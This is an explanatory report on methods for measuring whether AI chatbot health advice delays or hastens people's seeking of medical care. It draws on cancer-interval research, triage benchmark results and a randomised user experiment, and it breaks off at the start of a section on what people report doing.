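# Measuring whether AI advice causes delays in seeking medical care

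## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

People have long consulted home medical books, websites and relatives about their symptoms before deciding whether to see a doctor. Many now ask a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary language. An AI consultation is an exchange in which a person asks an AI system about their own symptoms or what to do about them. Care-seeking is contacting a health professional or service about a symptom. The question is whether AI consultations make people seek care later or sooner than they otherwise would, and whether the change harms them.

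Most of the tools for answering this question are older than chatbots. For decades, cancer researchers have timed the steps between a first symptom and a diagnosis, and courts have argued over what to award a patient whose doctor's mistake reduced the chance of recovery.

### A chain of three effects

An AI consultation can harm someone through delay only if the advice changes what the person does, that change leads them to see a clinician later, and the delay makes their outcome worse.

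The effect of the advice can stop at any of these steps. A man with a cough reads a reassuring reply and books an appointment anyway. A woman rings her surgery a week earlier than she had planned, but gets the same slot she would have got by waiting. Someone puts off a visit about a sprained wrist for ten days, and the wrist heals. Because some effects stop at each step, changes in health will be much rarer than changes in behaviour. Suppose that out of 10,000 consultations, 1,000 change what the person does, 600 change the date of a visit and 6 change the outcome. A researcher would then have 1,000 changes to find by asking people about their plans, but only 6 by counting complications.

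AI advice can lengthen or shorten the time before someone seeks care. A woman of 50 with rectal bleeding reads that haemorrhoids are the most likely cause and, falsely reassured, waits three months to see a doctor. A man without insurance uses a chatbot in place of a visit he cannot pay for, and his wait may grow even if everything he reads is accurate. Another man, who thought his slurred speech was due to tiredness, learns from a chatbot that it can be a sign of stroke and calls an ambulance. Some visits are also unnecessary. A parent reads that a child's cold will clear up by itself and which signs would call for a doctor, and the child is well by the weekend. In a clinic's records, that family looks the same as one that stayed away when it should have come.

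Real cases are harder to classify. Swenson and Sanders (2026), in *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, interviewed Tiffany Davis, a Texan who typically consults ChatGPT before scheduling medical appointments and relies on it to judge whether a symptom is serious. They also interviewed Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and uses chatbots to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or monitor an ailment herself. Each woman probably avoids some unnecessary visits and delays some necessary ones. In the Gallup poll behind West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), the effects respondents reported included both skipped visits and problems caught earlier.

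### How many people ask, and why

About a third of American adults use AI for health questions, though the figure depends on how the question is worded. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) asked in February and March about use in the past year and found 32%. West Health and Gallup asked in late 2025 about the past 30 days and found one in four, or about 66 million people. Regular use is growing quickly, with 29% using AI for health information at least monthly in KFF's May 2026 poll, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026).

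These polls probably miss some exposure to AI advice. As KFF pointed out, many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year. Some of those adults will have read AI advice without looking for it.

Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, up from 230 million in January 2026, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Only some of these questions could affect whether or when people seek care. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans had shared over a year. About one conversation in ten was mainly about health, more than for any other subject, and 49% of the people in the study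 had at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject. Health came up in 22% of all conversations when emotional support was included, and about a quarter of those were questions about a symptom or condition. An opt-in panel may not be representative of the country, but its data show what people typed, whereas a poll relies on what they remember.

Using chatbots to decide whether to see a doctor is less common but not rare. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of all adults use chatbots for this and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. KFF's March figure for help in deciding whether to seek care was 16%, close to the 15% despite the polls' different wording.

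Speed is the most common motive. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users called quick or immediate advice a major reason. Fewer users cited cost or access, but these reasons matter more here because people who cannot easily see a doctor may be using the chatbot as a replacement. In the KFF poll, 19% named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% named having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. This lack of access was a major reason for 38% of users under 30 and 6% of those aged 50 and over. West Health asked recent users to answer yes or no to each reason and got slightly lower figures on the closest matches, with 14% unable to pay for a visit and 16% unable to reach a doctor. Larger shares did not want to pay for a visit (27%) or wanted help outside normal hours (42%), and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past. OpenAI's own data also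 suggest that access matters. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports the company's count of nearly 600,000 health messages a week from underserved rural communities in the United States.

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Income groups seem to differ more sharply in why they ask. West Health found that 32% of adults earning under $24,000 a year had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

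### What would have happened otherwise

To say that advice lengthened someone's wait is to compare the wait with one that never took place. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person if one thing had been different, here the AI consultation. Suppose a woman notices a lump on 1 March, asks a chatbot about it that evening and sees her doctor on 12 April, 42 days later. Had she not asked, she would have gone on 22 March, after 21 days. Writing T(1) for her wait with the consultation and T(0) for her wait without it, the effect on her is

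T(1) − T(0) = 42 − 21 = 21 days.

Nobody can observe both numbers. The woman did ask, so T(0), the number for the case where she didn't, has to be estimated. A poll that asks people whether they would otherwise have seen a doctor leaves that estimate to the respondents. T(0) is also vague until someone specifies whether she would have searched the web, called a nurse, or done nothing instead.

The obvious substitute is to compare people who consulted an AI system with people who did not. This goes wrong when the two groups differ in some other way that also affects the wait, a problem known as confounding. Suppose that people who cannot afford a visit wait 60 days and everyone else waits 20, and that AI advice makes no difference to anybody. If 40% of AI users and 10% of non-users cannot afford a visit, the average waits are:

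- users: 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 days
- non-users: 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 days

The 12-day gap between users' and non-users' waits comes entirely from differences in income, though it appears to come from AI. It disappears when poorer users are compared with poorer non-users, and richer users with richer non-users. The income figures above show that the bias could just as easily run the other way. If AI users are richer than non-users, as they were in the Pew survey, their easier access to doctors could hide a real increase in waits caused by AI.

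Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, which might include income but not how worried each person was before typing the question. Randomly assigning people to AI or no AI addresses this problem because income and worry will then be roughly balanced across the two groups.

### Measuring a difference

Risk is the share of a group to whom something happens in a given period. If 30 of 1,000 people who put off a visit develop a serious complication within a year, their risk is 3%. If 20 of 1,000 similar people who went promptly develop one, their risk is 2%. The risk difference is 1 percentage point, or 10 extra complications per 1,000 people. The risk ratio is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. A journalist could fairly report this as a 50% increase or as one more case per 100 people, and readers would form very different impressions. The risk difference is usually more useful for judging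 how much harm a practice does, because when the risk is tiny, even a large ratio may mean very few extra cases.

Studies that follow patients over time often report a hazard ratio instead. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens among those who have not yet had it. If 4% of the surviving patients in one group die each month, and 2% in another, the hazard ratio is 2. But after 24 months, about 62% of the first group (1 − 0.96²⁴) and 38% of the second (1 − 0.98²⁴) have died, so the ratio of the two risks is only about 1.6. The two ratios are nearly equal when events are rare and differ more as events become common.

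In a study of care-seeking, the event could be the first visit to a doctor, so it need not be a bad one. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for AI users would then mean that, at any moment, those who had not yet gone were 20% less likely to go than comparable non-users. A ratio below 1 here means longer waits.

Any estimate from a sample is uncertain, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. West Health's poll had a maximum margin of error of 2.1 percentage points at the 95% level, so the interval around its 25% figure is about 22.9% to 27.1%. If pollsters repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Smaller groups give wider intervals. KFF's margin in March was 3 points for all adults but 6 points for AI health users, so although 19% of those users named cost, the true share could plausibly be from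 13% to 25%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise in monthly use from 17% to 29%, even if the margin on the earlier figure was twice KFF's usual 3 points.

A ratio of 1 means no difference. A hazard ratio of 1.3 with an interval from 0.9 to 1.9 is compatible with a slight benefit, no effect or a near doubling of the hazard, so it does not prove that delay is harmless. The interval accounts only for chance. In the confounding example, a study of a million people would give a very narrow interval around 12 days, even though the true effect is zero.

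Cancer stage describes how far a cancer has spread when doctors assess it. In the common four-stage scheme, stage I is usually a small tumour confined to where it began, stages II and III are larger or have reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and stage IV has spread to distant parts of the body. Treatment generally works better at earlier stages, so researchers can use stage to estimate harm without waiting years to count deaths. For example, if five-year survival is 90% for stages I and II and 40% for stages III and IV, and 60 of 100 patients are in the early group, then 54 early-stage and 16 late-stage patients survive five years, a total of 70. If longer waits moved 10 patients from the early group to the late group, the total would be 45 + 20 = 65. This prediction of five extra deaths assumes that the ten patients who moved have the same outlook as other late-stage patients. That assumption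 may be wrong, since some cancers reach stage IV quickly however promptly the patient acts.

### The average effect and the single case

Whether AI advice delays care can be asked about a population or about one person, and the two questions are easily confused. The first is whether people who consult AI systems reach care later, on average, and come to harm more often as a result of consulting them. A health service needs that answer to decide whether to recommend a chatbot. The second is whether a person who has already come to harm would have avoided it without the advice. A court has to consider the second question in a case such as the lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

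Knowing whether AI advice changes the average wait for care does not settle whether it delays care for some people, or vice versa. Suppose ten people consult a chatbot, and three see a doctor 20 days later than they otherwise would have, three go 20 days sooner, and four go when they would have gone anyway. The average effect is zero, and a large, well-run trial would correctly find no change in the average wait. Yet three people waited almost three weeks longer because of what they read, which could be dangerous if one of them had appendicitis. Conversely, a well-documented case in which advice kept someone at home shows that such harm occurs, but not how often it occurs or how many other people went sooner.

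To estimate the average effect of the advice, researchers need many people and a fair comparison group, but they don't need to know which individuals the advice affected. In a single case, the chat log may preserve every word the person read, and a medical record may give the hour of the visit. But researchers still don't know T(0), the time when that person would have sought care without the advice, or how the disease would have progressed if treatment had begun then.

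## Intervals and delay: when the clock starts and stops

The length of a wait depends on which days count as its start and end. The woman who noticed a lump on 1 March waited 42 days to see her doctor, but she may have felt a slight thickening in February and not worried about it. She may also have mentioned the lump to a nurse during a blood test on 2 April, ten days before she saw her doctor. Starting the count in February or ending it on 2 April would change the measured wait, and therefore the estimate of how the chatbot's advice affected it.

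Cancer researchers had this problem long before chatbots. Their studies measured waits in so many ways that nobody could reliably compare results across countries. In 2010 a group that included GPs, psychologists and epidemiologists met to agree on common definitions. The resulting paper, *The Aarhus statement* (Weller, Vedsted and colleagues, 2012), defines four dates: first symptom, first presentation, referral and diagnosis.

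### Four dates and the intervals between them

The date of first symptom is when a person first notices a bodily change or symptom. This could be the date they noticed any change, began to think of it as a symptom, first saw a reason to discuss it with a professional, or noticed an alarm symptom, meaning one that carries a high risk of serious disease. Weller and colleagues accept all four dates but ask researchers to state which they used.

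First presentation ends the patient interval and begins the diagnostic interval. It is the earliest point at which a clinician seeing the patient could have ordered tests or made a referral for "possible important pathology, including cancer", given the patient's symptoms, signs, history and other risk factors. The visit counts even if the clinician did neither, as when a doctor hears about rectal bleeding and only prescribes haemorrhoid cream. A visit about a sore knee does not count if the bleeding never came up.

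Referral is the transfer of responsibility from one provider to another, usually from a GP to a specialist. Sending someone for an X-ray while the GP stays in charge is not a referral. Researchers should choose the date of diagnosis from a published ranking of possible dates, such as the one European cancer registries use, and explain their choice.

The patient interval covers two different activities, working out what a symptom means and getting to see someone about it. In *The Andersen Model of Total Patient Delay*, Walter, Webster and colleagues (2012) reviewed an older scheme that divided the time from symptom to treatment into five stages of "delay". Out of 13,392 abstracts, they found only ten papers, on eight studies, that had applied it. Those studies gave strong evidence for a period of interpreting symptoms but little evidence for a separate stage between deciding to see a doctor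 and acting on that decision, which counts against the common belief that people mostly delay out of denial.

Walter and colleagues proposed the Model of Pathways to Treatment, which has four intervals. The appraisal interval runs from noticing a bodily change to seeing a reason to discuss it with a professional. The help-seeking interval runs from that point to the first consultation. The diagnostic interval runs from the first consultation to diagnosis, and the pre-treatment interval runs from diagnosis to the start of treatment.

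AI advice can affect several of these intervals. A reassuring reply may lengthen the appraisal interval, and a reply that urges a visit may end it. The help-seeking interval depends more on practical obstacles. *I never thought to bring them up to the doctor* lists having no insurance, being unable to leave work and having no regular provider, and says these can send someone back to judging the symptom on their own. *Explaining time elapsed prior to cancer diagnosis* notes that patients also return to appraisal after an inconclusive first visit. For example, a man whose doctor told him to come back if the pain persisted may ask a chatbot whether it has persisted long enough. If the reply keeps him at home, it lengthens his diagnostic interval but not his patient interval.

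### How long people usually wait

*The patient, diagnostic, and treatment intervals in adult patients with cancer* (Petrova, Špacírová and colleagues, 2022) pooled 410 articles from 68 countries. For most cancers in high-income countries, at least half of patients saw a health professional within about a month of their first symptom. This patient interval was generally 1.5 to 4 times as long in lower-income countries. The table gives pooled medians in days, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

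| Cancer | Patient interval, high-income countries | Patient interval, lower-income countries | Diagnostic interval, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 32 (24–45) | 58 (35–92) | 25 (21–28) |
| Lung | 22 (20–30) | 33 (28–59) | 43 (34–53) |
| Colorectal | 29 (22–32) | 90 (43–279) | 63 (48–78) |
| Head and neck | 31 (30–58) | 60 (45–90) | 35 (26–50) |
| Melanoma | 70 (25–764) | 118 (85–150) | 29 (18–35) |
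| Lymphoma | 20 (16–27) | 28 (21–42) | 69 (44–82) |

Some of these figures are unreliable. The melanoma estimate for high-income countries comes from seven studies with widely differing results, so its uncertainty range extends past two years.

If AI advice added two weeks to the median colorectal patient interval of 29 days, it would lengthen that interval by about half but add only about 15% to the roughly 90 days between symptom and diagnosis. A study that recorded only the total time could easily miss the change.

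### One patient's dates

Consider an invented patient, a man of 57 who turns out to have bowel cancer.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 0 | He notices that his stools are looser than usual |
| 9 March | 7 | First AI consultation: the reply suggests a change of diet, and a doctor if the problem lasts three weeks |
| 23 March | 21 | He describes the problem to a pharmacist and buys tablets for diarrhoea |
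| 11 April | 40 | He sees blood in the toilet |
| 12 April | 41 | Second AI consultation: the reply tells him to see a doctor, and he decides to go |
| 20 April | 49 | He rings the surgery, whose first free appointment is on 6 May |
| 27 April | 56 | Third AI consultation: he asks how to describe his symptoms |
| 6 May | 65 | A doctor sees him and refers him to a specialist |
| 1 July | 121 | A biopsy confirms cancer |

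His intervals are:

- appraisal interval, 2 March to 12 April: 41 days
- help-seeking interval, 12 April to 6 May: 24 days
- patient interval: 41 + 24 = 65 days
- diagnostic interval, 6 May to 1 July: 56 days
- first symptom to diagnosis: 65 + 56 = 121 days

If the clock started at the first alarm symptom, the blood on 11 April, his patient interval would be 25 days instead of 65.

Sixteen of the 24 help-seeking days came after he rang the surgery, while he waited for a free appointment. In *Assessment of time intervals in the pathway to oral cancer diagnosis*, Varela-Centelles, López-Cedrún and colleagues (2017) point out that studies of oral cancer have traditionally counted such waits as the patient's delay, though the waits also depend on the health service. Among their 74 patients in Spain, the median wait for a primary care appointment was only 1.5 days, but it can be much longer elsewhere.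 A study of AI advice should record both the day a person asks for an appointment and the day of the visit, because the advice can change when someone rings but not how many appointments are free.

Under the Aarhus definition, first presentation is still 6 May, because the pharmacist could give advice and sell tablets but could not order tests or refer him. In a country where pharmacists can refer patients for cancer tests, it would be 23 March. A loose reading of "first contact" would also end the patient interval on 23 March, because the pharmacist is a health professional. The patient interval would then last 21 days and the diagnostic interval 100.

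### Could an AI consultation be the first presentation?

The same criterion rules out the chatbot, which is not a clinician seeing the patient and could not arrange a colonoscopy. The case would be harder if a health service's own chatbot took a patient's history and passed it to a doctor. First presentation would then reasonably be the moment when the doctor had the history and could have acted on it. If the software could order the colonoscopy itself, the 2012 wording would not clearly apply, and researchers would have to state their own rule.

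If a researcher did count the first AI consultation, the man's patient interval would fall to 7 days and his diagnostic interval would rise to 114, while the total stayed at 121. The 58 days when the chatbot's advice could have kept him at home would move into the interval that readers associate with slow doctors and hospitals.

Comparisons between AI users and other people would also be misleading under this rule. If the man had a neighbour with the same symptoms who never used AI and also saw a doctor on day 65, the man's wait would be recorded as 7 days and the neighbour's as 65. AI would appear to speed up care, however bad its advice was, because using it stopped the clock.

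The first AI consultation still matters because it may be the earliest point at which good advice could have led the patient to see a doctor. Researchers can record it as an event within the patient interval, with 7 days before it and 58 after.

### When an interval contains a delay

An interval is a length of time, and delay is the part of it that should and could have been avoided. Weller and colleagues advise against the term "patient delay", and Walter and colleagues call "delay" value-laden and often inaccurate. In *Patient delay in cancer diagnosis*, Dobson, Russell and Rubin (2014) keep the word but complain that researchers use it for three things: an interval, an interval that someone judges too long, and an event that held the patient up. They suggest "prolonged interval" for the second, and would write that a lack of appointments caused delay rather than that the patient delayed.

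The simplest way to identify delay is a fixed cut-off. According to *Patient delay in cancer studies*, Pack and Gallo introduced the idea of patient delay in 1938 and arbitrarily defined "undue" delay as three months or more. Many later studies used the same limit, but Dobson and colleagues found limits as short as one week. Other studies derive the cut-off from their own data. *Socioeconomic patient characteristics predict delay in cancer diagnosis*, a Danish cohort study, defined long patient delay as more than 60 days, which covered roughly the slowest quarter of its patients. A cut-off set this way always classifies about a quarter of patients as delayed, even if they all seek care quickly.

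The man with bowel cancer, whose interval was 65 days, is late under the Danish rule but not under a 90-day rule. Neither rule accounts for his symptoms. Dobson and colleagues argue that limits should depend on the symptom, because it is reasonable to wait much longer before seeking care for hoarseness than for coughing up blood. Symptom-based limits can still be odd. Some studies counted anyone with unusual bleeding as late after a week, although a British GP at the time was unlikely to refer a patient who had had rectal bleeding for only a week.

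Cut-offs also discard information about the effect of advice. If a chatbot's reassurance lengthens someone's wait from 20 days to 80, a study with a 90-day cut-off will miss the change, but it will classify someone whose wait grows from 89 days to 91 as delayed.

Alternatively, experts can read each history and judge whether earlier care was warranted. Suppose they decide that three weeks of loose stools at age 57 called for a doctor. By that standard, the man should have rung the surgery on 23 March, but he rang on 20 April, a delay of 28 days. Had he rung on time and waited the same 16 days for an appointment, he would have seen the doctor on 8 April, before he noticed any blood. The first AI reply had given the same three-week limit as the reviewers, so it would be hard to blame the delay on that advice.

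*National Cancer Diagnosis Audits for England 2018 versus 2014* (Swann, McPhail and colleagues, 2023) used both approaches, drawing on GPs' records of 64,489 cancers diagnosed in 2018. The diagnostic interval exceeded 90 days in 20.8% of patients, and GPs perceived an avoidable delay in 23.4%. These percentages are similar but may describe largely different patients. GPs could report delays before the first visit, which a limit on the diagnostic interval cannot detect. They perceived avoidable delay before that visit in 20.7% of rectal cancers and 9.2% of breast cancers.

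Those GPs were assessing care in which their own practices had taken part, so their review was not independent. Outside experts would also be prone to hindsight bias, because anyone who knows that a patient had cancer will tend to find the early symptoms more alarming than they seemed at the time. To limit this, reviewers could judge a mix of cancer and harmless cases without knowing the diagnosis or whether the person had used AI. Each history would also need at least two reviewers because, as Dobson and colleagues note, clinicians disagree about how long a wait is appropriate for particular symptoms.

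Expert review is too slow for tens of thousands of patients, so the most practical design is probably to compare intervals in days for everyone and have experts judge delay in a sample. Weller and colleagues also favour keeping intervals in days when researchers relate them to survival, because splitting them at a cut-off worsens the bias that arises when the sickest patients get the fastest diagnosis.

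### Errors in the dates

Many symptoms have no clear first day. Coxon, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *The Aarhus statement on cancer diagnostic research*, turned the Aarhus definitions into survey questions and tested them with 25 cancer patients, 18 people without cancer, four GPs and six researchers. Many of the questions still confused people, especially those about vague or long-standing symptoms. One lung cancer patient, given a fictional smoker's history, picked the date when the cough changed character. A GP described people who had come back with the same complaints for eight or ten years. When no single visit is clearly the first presentation, Coxon and colleagues recommend choosing a "date of best fit" and explaining how it was chosen.

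Most studies rely on what patients report after diagnosis, which makes them prone to recall bias, a systematic error in what people report about the past. Once diagnosed, a patient may see a twinge they had ignored as the start of the disease. To reduce this error, Weller and colleagues suggest calendar landmarking, in which an interviewer helps the patient place symptoms relative to memorable events such as birthdays and holidays. Varela-Centelles and colleagues checked patients' dates against relatives' accounts and clinical records.

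People remember when they were diagnosed better than when the process began. *Concordance of self-reported and medical chart information on cancer diagnosis and treatment* found that the month and year patients gave for their breast cancer diagnosis matched their records in 93.5% of cases. But a patient and a GP may date the diagnosis differently. One bowel cancer patient told Coxon and colleagues that the diagnosis came when a doctor was 90% sure, although the biopsy result arrived a week later. Most of the GPs used the date of laboratory confirmation.

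The source of the dates can change the result considerably. The median patient interval was 2 days in the English audit, 10 days in a similar audit of 2009–2010, and around a month for many cancers in the pooled studies. Patients may have become quicker to seek care, and the mix of cancers differs. But GPs often record little about when symptoms began, and Swann and colleagues note that this interval is known to be difficult to measure.

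A more serious gap is that people who never see a clinician have no date of first presentation. Suppose ten people have the same symptom. Without AI, nine would see a doctor after 20 days and one after 60, an average of 24. With AI, the nine still go after 20 days, but the tenth is falsely reassured and never goes. A study of people who saw a doctor would find an average of 20 days, so AI would appear to have shortened the wait. Petrova and colleagues warn of a related survivor bias in interview studies, which miss patients who die soon after their symptoms start or are too ill to take part. The remedy is to enrol people when the symptom appears and keep them in the analysis even if they have not yet seen a doctor.

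### What chat logs and diaries can add

A time-stamped chat log would partly solve the problem of establishing dates. The man's log shows that his symptom had begun by 9 March. If he typed that his stomach had been upset "for about a week", the log also records an estimate of the onset that he made after seven days rather than four months. It contains the exact advice and shows how long before his visit he received it.

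The log would not show when he first noticed the change, what he bought at the pharmacy or whether he ever saw a doctor. Researchers would have to link it to medical records, with his consent. Some questions in the log might be about a relative, and he might have deleted others. He might also have read AI summaries in a search engine or used a second chatbot. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a four-week diary study in China, found three participants who had each used eight different AI tools.

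Logs could also introduce a bias, because only AI users have them. If users read their logs and remember ten early days of symptoms that other people forget, users will seem to have waited ten days longer. It is safer to date symptoms the same way for both groups and use the logs to estimate the error in remembered dates.

Cao and colleagues asked 25 patients to record their health consultations with AI tools and clinicians every day for four weeks. Of the 587 diary entries that reported a consultation, 478 involved only AI, 80 involved both AI and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. Participants averaged about 22 entries with AI each. The rate would be lower in the general population, since the researchers recruited people who were managing an active health problem, had used AI before and expected several medical visits that month. They also paid participants $1.50 for each valid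 entry but nothing for days without a consultation, which gave them a reason to consult AI or a clinician.

The participants asked AI for advice before, between and after visits. One woman with an ear problem went to hospital after two chatbots stressed how serious it could be. Another learned from a chatbot that harmless changes usually pass within a day or two, and judged hers to be harmless. A third, whose doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day, decided to talk it over with a chatbot and her family first. The diaries do not show what any of them would have done without AI, and without a comparison group the study cannot show whether AI lengthened anyone's wait. Cao and colleagues warn that a gentle explanation could lead someone to put off urgent care, which they call "misplaced calm", but they report no case of it.

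Repeated use also complicates the counterfactual. For the man with bowel cancer, "without AI" could mean without any of the three consultations or without only one of them. The first consultation may have made him comfortable about waiting, while the second sent him to the doctor. If the first lengthened his delay by two weeks and the second shortened it by two, a survey that recorded only whether he had used AI would show no effect, even though the first consultation had delayed him.

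## What AI advice has been shown to change: answers, intentions and visits

Most studies of AI health advice have measured only the chatbot's reply or the person's plan to see a doctor, not whether the person went. Replies are the easiest to test because researchers can send a chatbot a thousand invented cases in a few days. To learn whether anyone went to a doctor, they need consent, medical records and weeks of follow-up.

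### What the replies recommend

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the condition needs, and over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care. The most widely reported test of AI triage is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, within days of its release in January 2026.

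The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as pulse and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle to getting care or a falsely reassuring or alarming remark. Every prompt required a one-letter answer: A to monitor the problem at home, B to see a doctor in the next few weeks, C to see one within 24 to 48 hours, or D to go to the emergency department now.

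Three physicians agreed on the correct answers. Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer. The headline result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies in that half.

That percentage represents 33 of 64 responses to only four vignettes, which covered an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. The referee also pointed out that the 16 variants had largely left the answers unchanged, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer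 independent tests.

The 52% and 17% figures are not estimates of how often people with real emergencies receive bad advice, because that depends on which emergencies people ask chatbots about. The journal's editors asked for data on actual use, but the researchers had none.

Over-triage was much more common than under-triage. Among the 480 responses to vignettes with a single correct answer, 119 were too urgent and 43 were not urgent enough. When a problem was safe to watch at home and the prompt gave only symptoms and history, 95% of responses recommended seeing a doctor. For one such problem, bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 31 of 32 responses. Two other vignettes with a single correct answer, a growing mole and back pain with signs of general illness, raised concern about cancer, and only 1 of the 64 responses to them was not urgent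 enough. If people followed advice like this exactly, it would cause more unnecessary visits than late ones.

Real users may not describe their symptoms so neutrally, and someone who hopes to avoid a visit may well add a falsely reassuring remark. In the vignettes where either of two neighbouring answers was acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the prompt contained a falsely reassuring or alarming remark, compared with 3.3% without one. Mentioning an obstacle to care made no significant difference.

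People also don't normally ask for a single-letter answer. The prompts told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. To test how much the format mattered, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the 60 basic vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). They used both the original wording and a version rewritten as a patient might put it, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary reply.

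| Wording and type of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, ordinary reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, ordinary reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format hardly changed overall accuracy, but it tripled the rate of under-triage in emergencies. Two other AI models scored the ordinary replies by converting each one's main recommendation into a letter. Every emergency reply they scored as under-triage received a C. For the ketoacidosis patient without laboratory results, the replies typically said to check glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. When the tested models had to answer the same message with a letter,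 they chose D every time.

So in these four cases, the under-triaged patients were still advised to be seen within a day or two at most. Hours can matter in a severe asthma attack, but a wait of a day or two is very different from advice that keeps someone with a tumour at home for two months. A study of delay should record how long people are advised to wait, as well as whether the advice was correct. The correct answer can also be disputed. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the replies did not agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department immediately.

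Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. They also could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored, because the models generated a new response for each format. Their result casts doubt on the 51.6% figure but does not show that chatbots are safe.

A real conversation often continues after the first reply. Of the ordinary replies in their test, 60% made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. What happens next depends on whether the person takes the reading, answers the question or understands the condition. *CARE-Bench* (2026), another test of AI triage, describes a reply about dizziness that combined self-care advice, a warning about when to seek urgent care and a request for more information. A worried reader could take that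 reply as permission to wait or as a reason to seek care.

### What people decide in an imagined case

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how people interpret such replies, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly develops a very severe headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

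The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have long since replaced all three.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the correct level of care in 56.3%, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. People using the models listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the correct level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with them, the control group chose the correct level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition.

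Information was lost both from participants to models and from models to participants. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 participants began with only part of the necessary information, though seven of them added more symptoms later. When a model did name a relevant condition, the participant often left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

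The replies were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People in all four groups, including the controls, tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Most chatbot users chose the wrong level of care, often one that was not urgent enough, but the controls made similar mistakes with no chatbot. Without a control group for comparison, readers might have blamed the chatbot for these mistakes. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the controls, but the difference was not statistically significant.

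Chatbots could have improved or worsened the choice by a few percentage points without Bean and colleagues detecting it. With 600 responses in each group and about 43% of them correct, the 95% confidence interval around the difference between two groups extends at least 5 percentage points in either direction.

It is unclear how far the results apply to current models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests but did not know whether their users would also do better. A model that asks good questions could draw out the symptoms people omit, but it cannot make them act on its conclusion. Simulated patients are a poor way to test whether users would do better. When Bean and colleagues had another AI model play the patient, the simulated patient chose the correct level of care in 57.3% of cases, and its results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would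 find difficult.

The participants also had nothing at stake. They earned £2.25, felt no pain and didn't have to pay for a visit or take time off work. They chose a level of care but not a day to seek it, so the experiment cannot show whether AI lengthens the patient interval. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on this experiment and the test of ChatGPT Health, Ranji argues that the decisive test will be how such tools perform in real-world triage.

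### What people report doing

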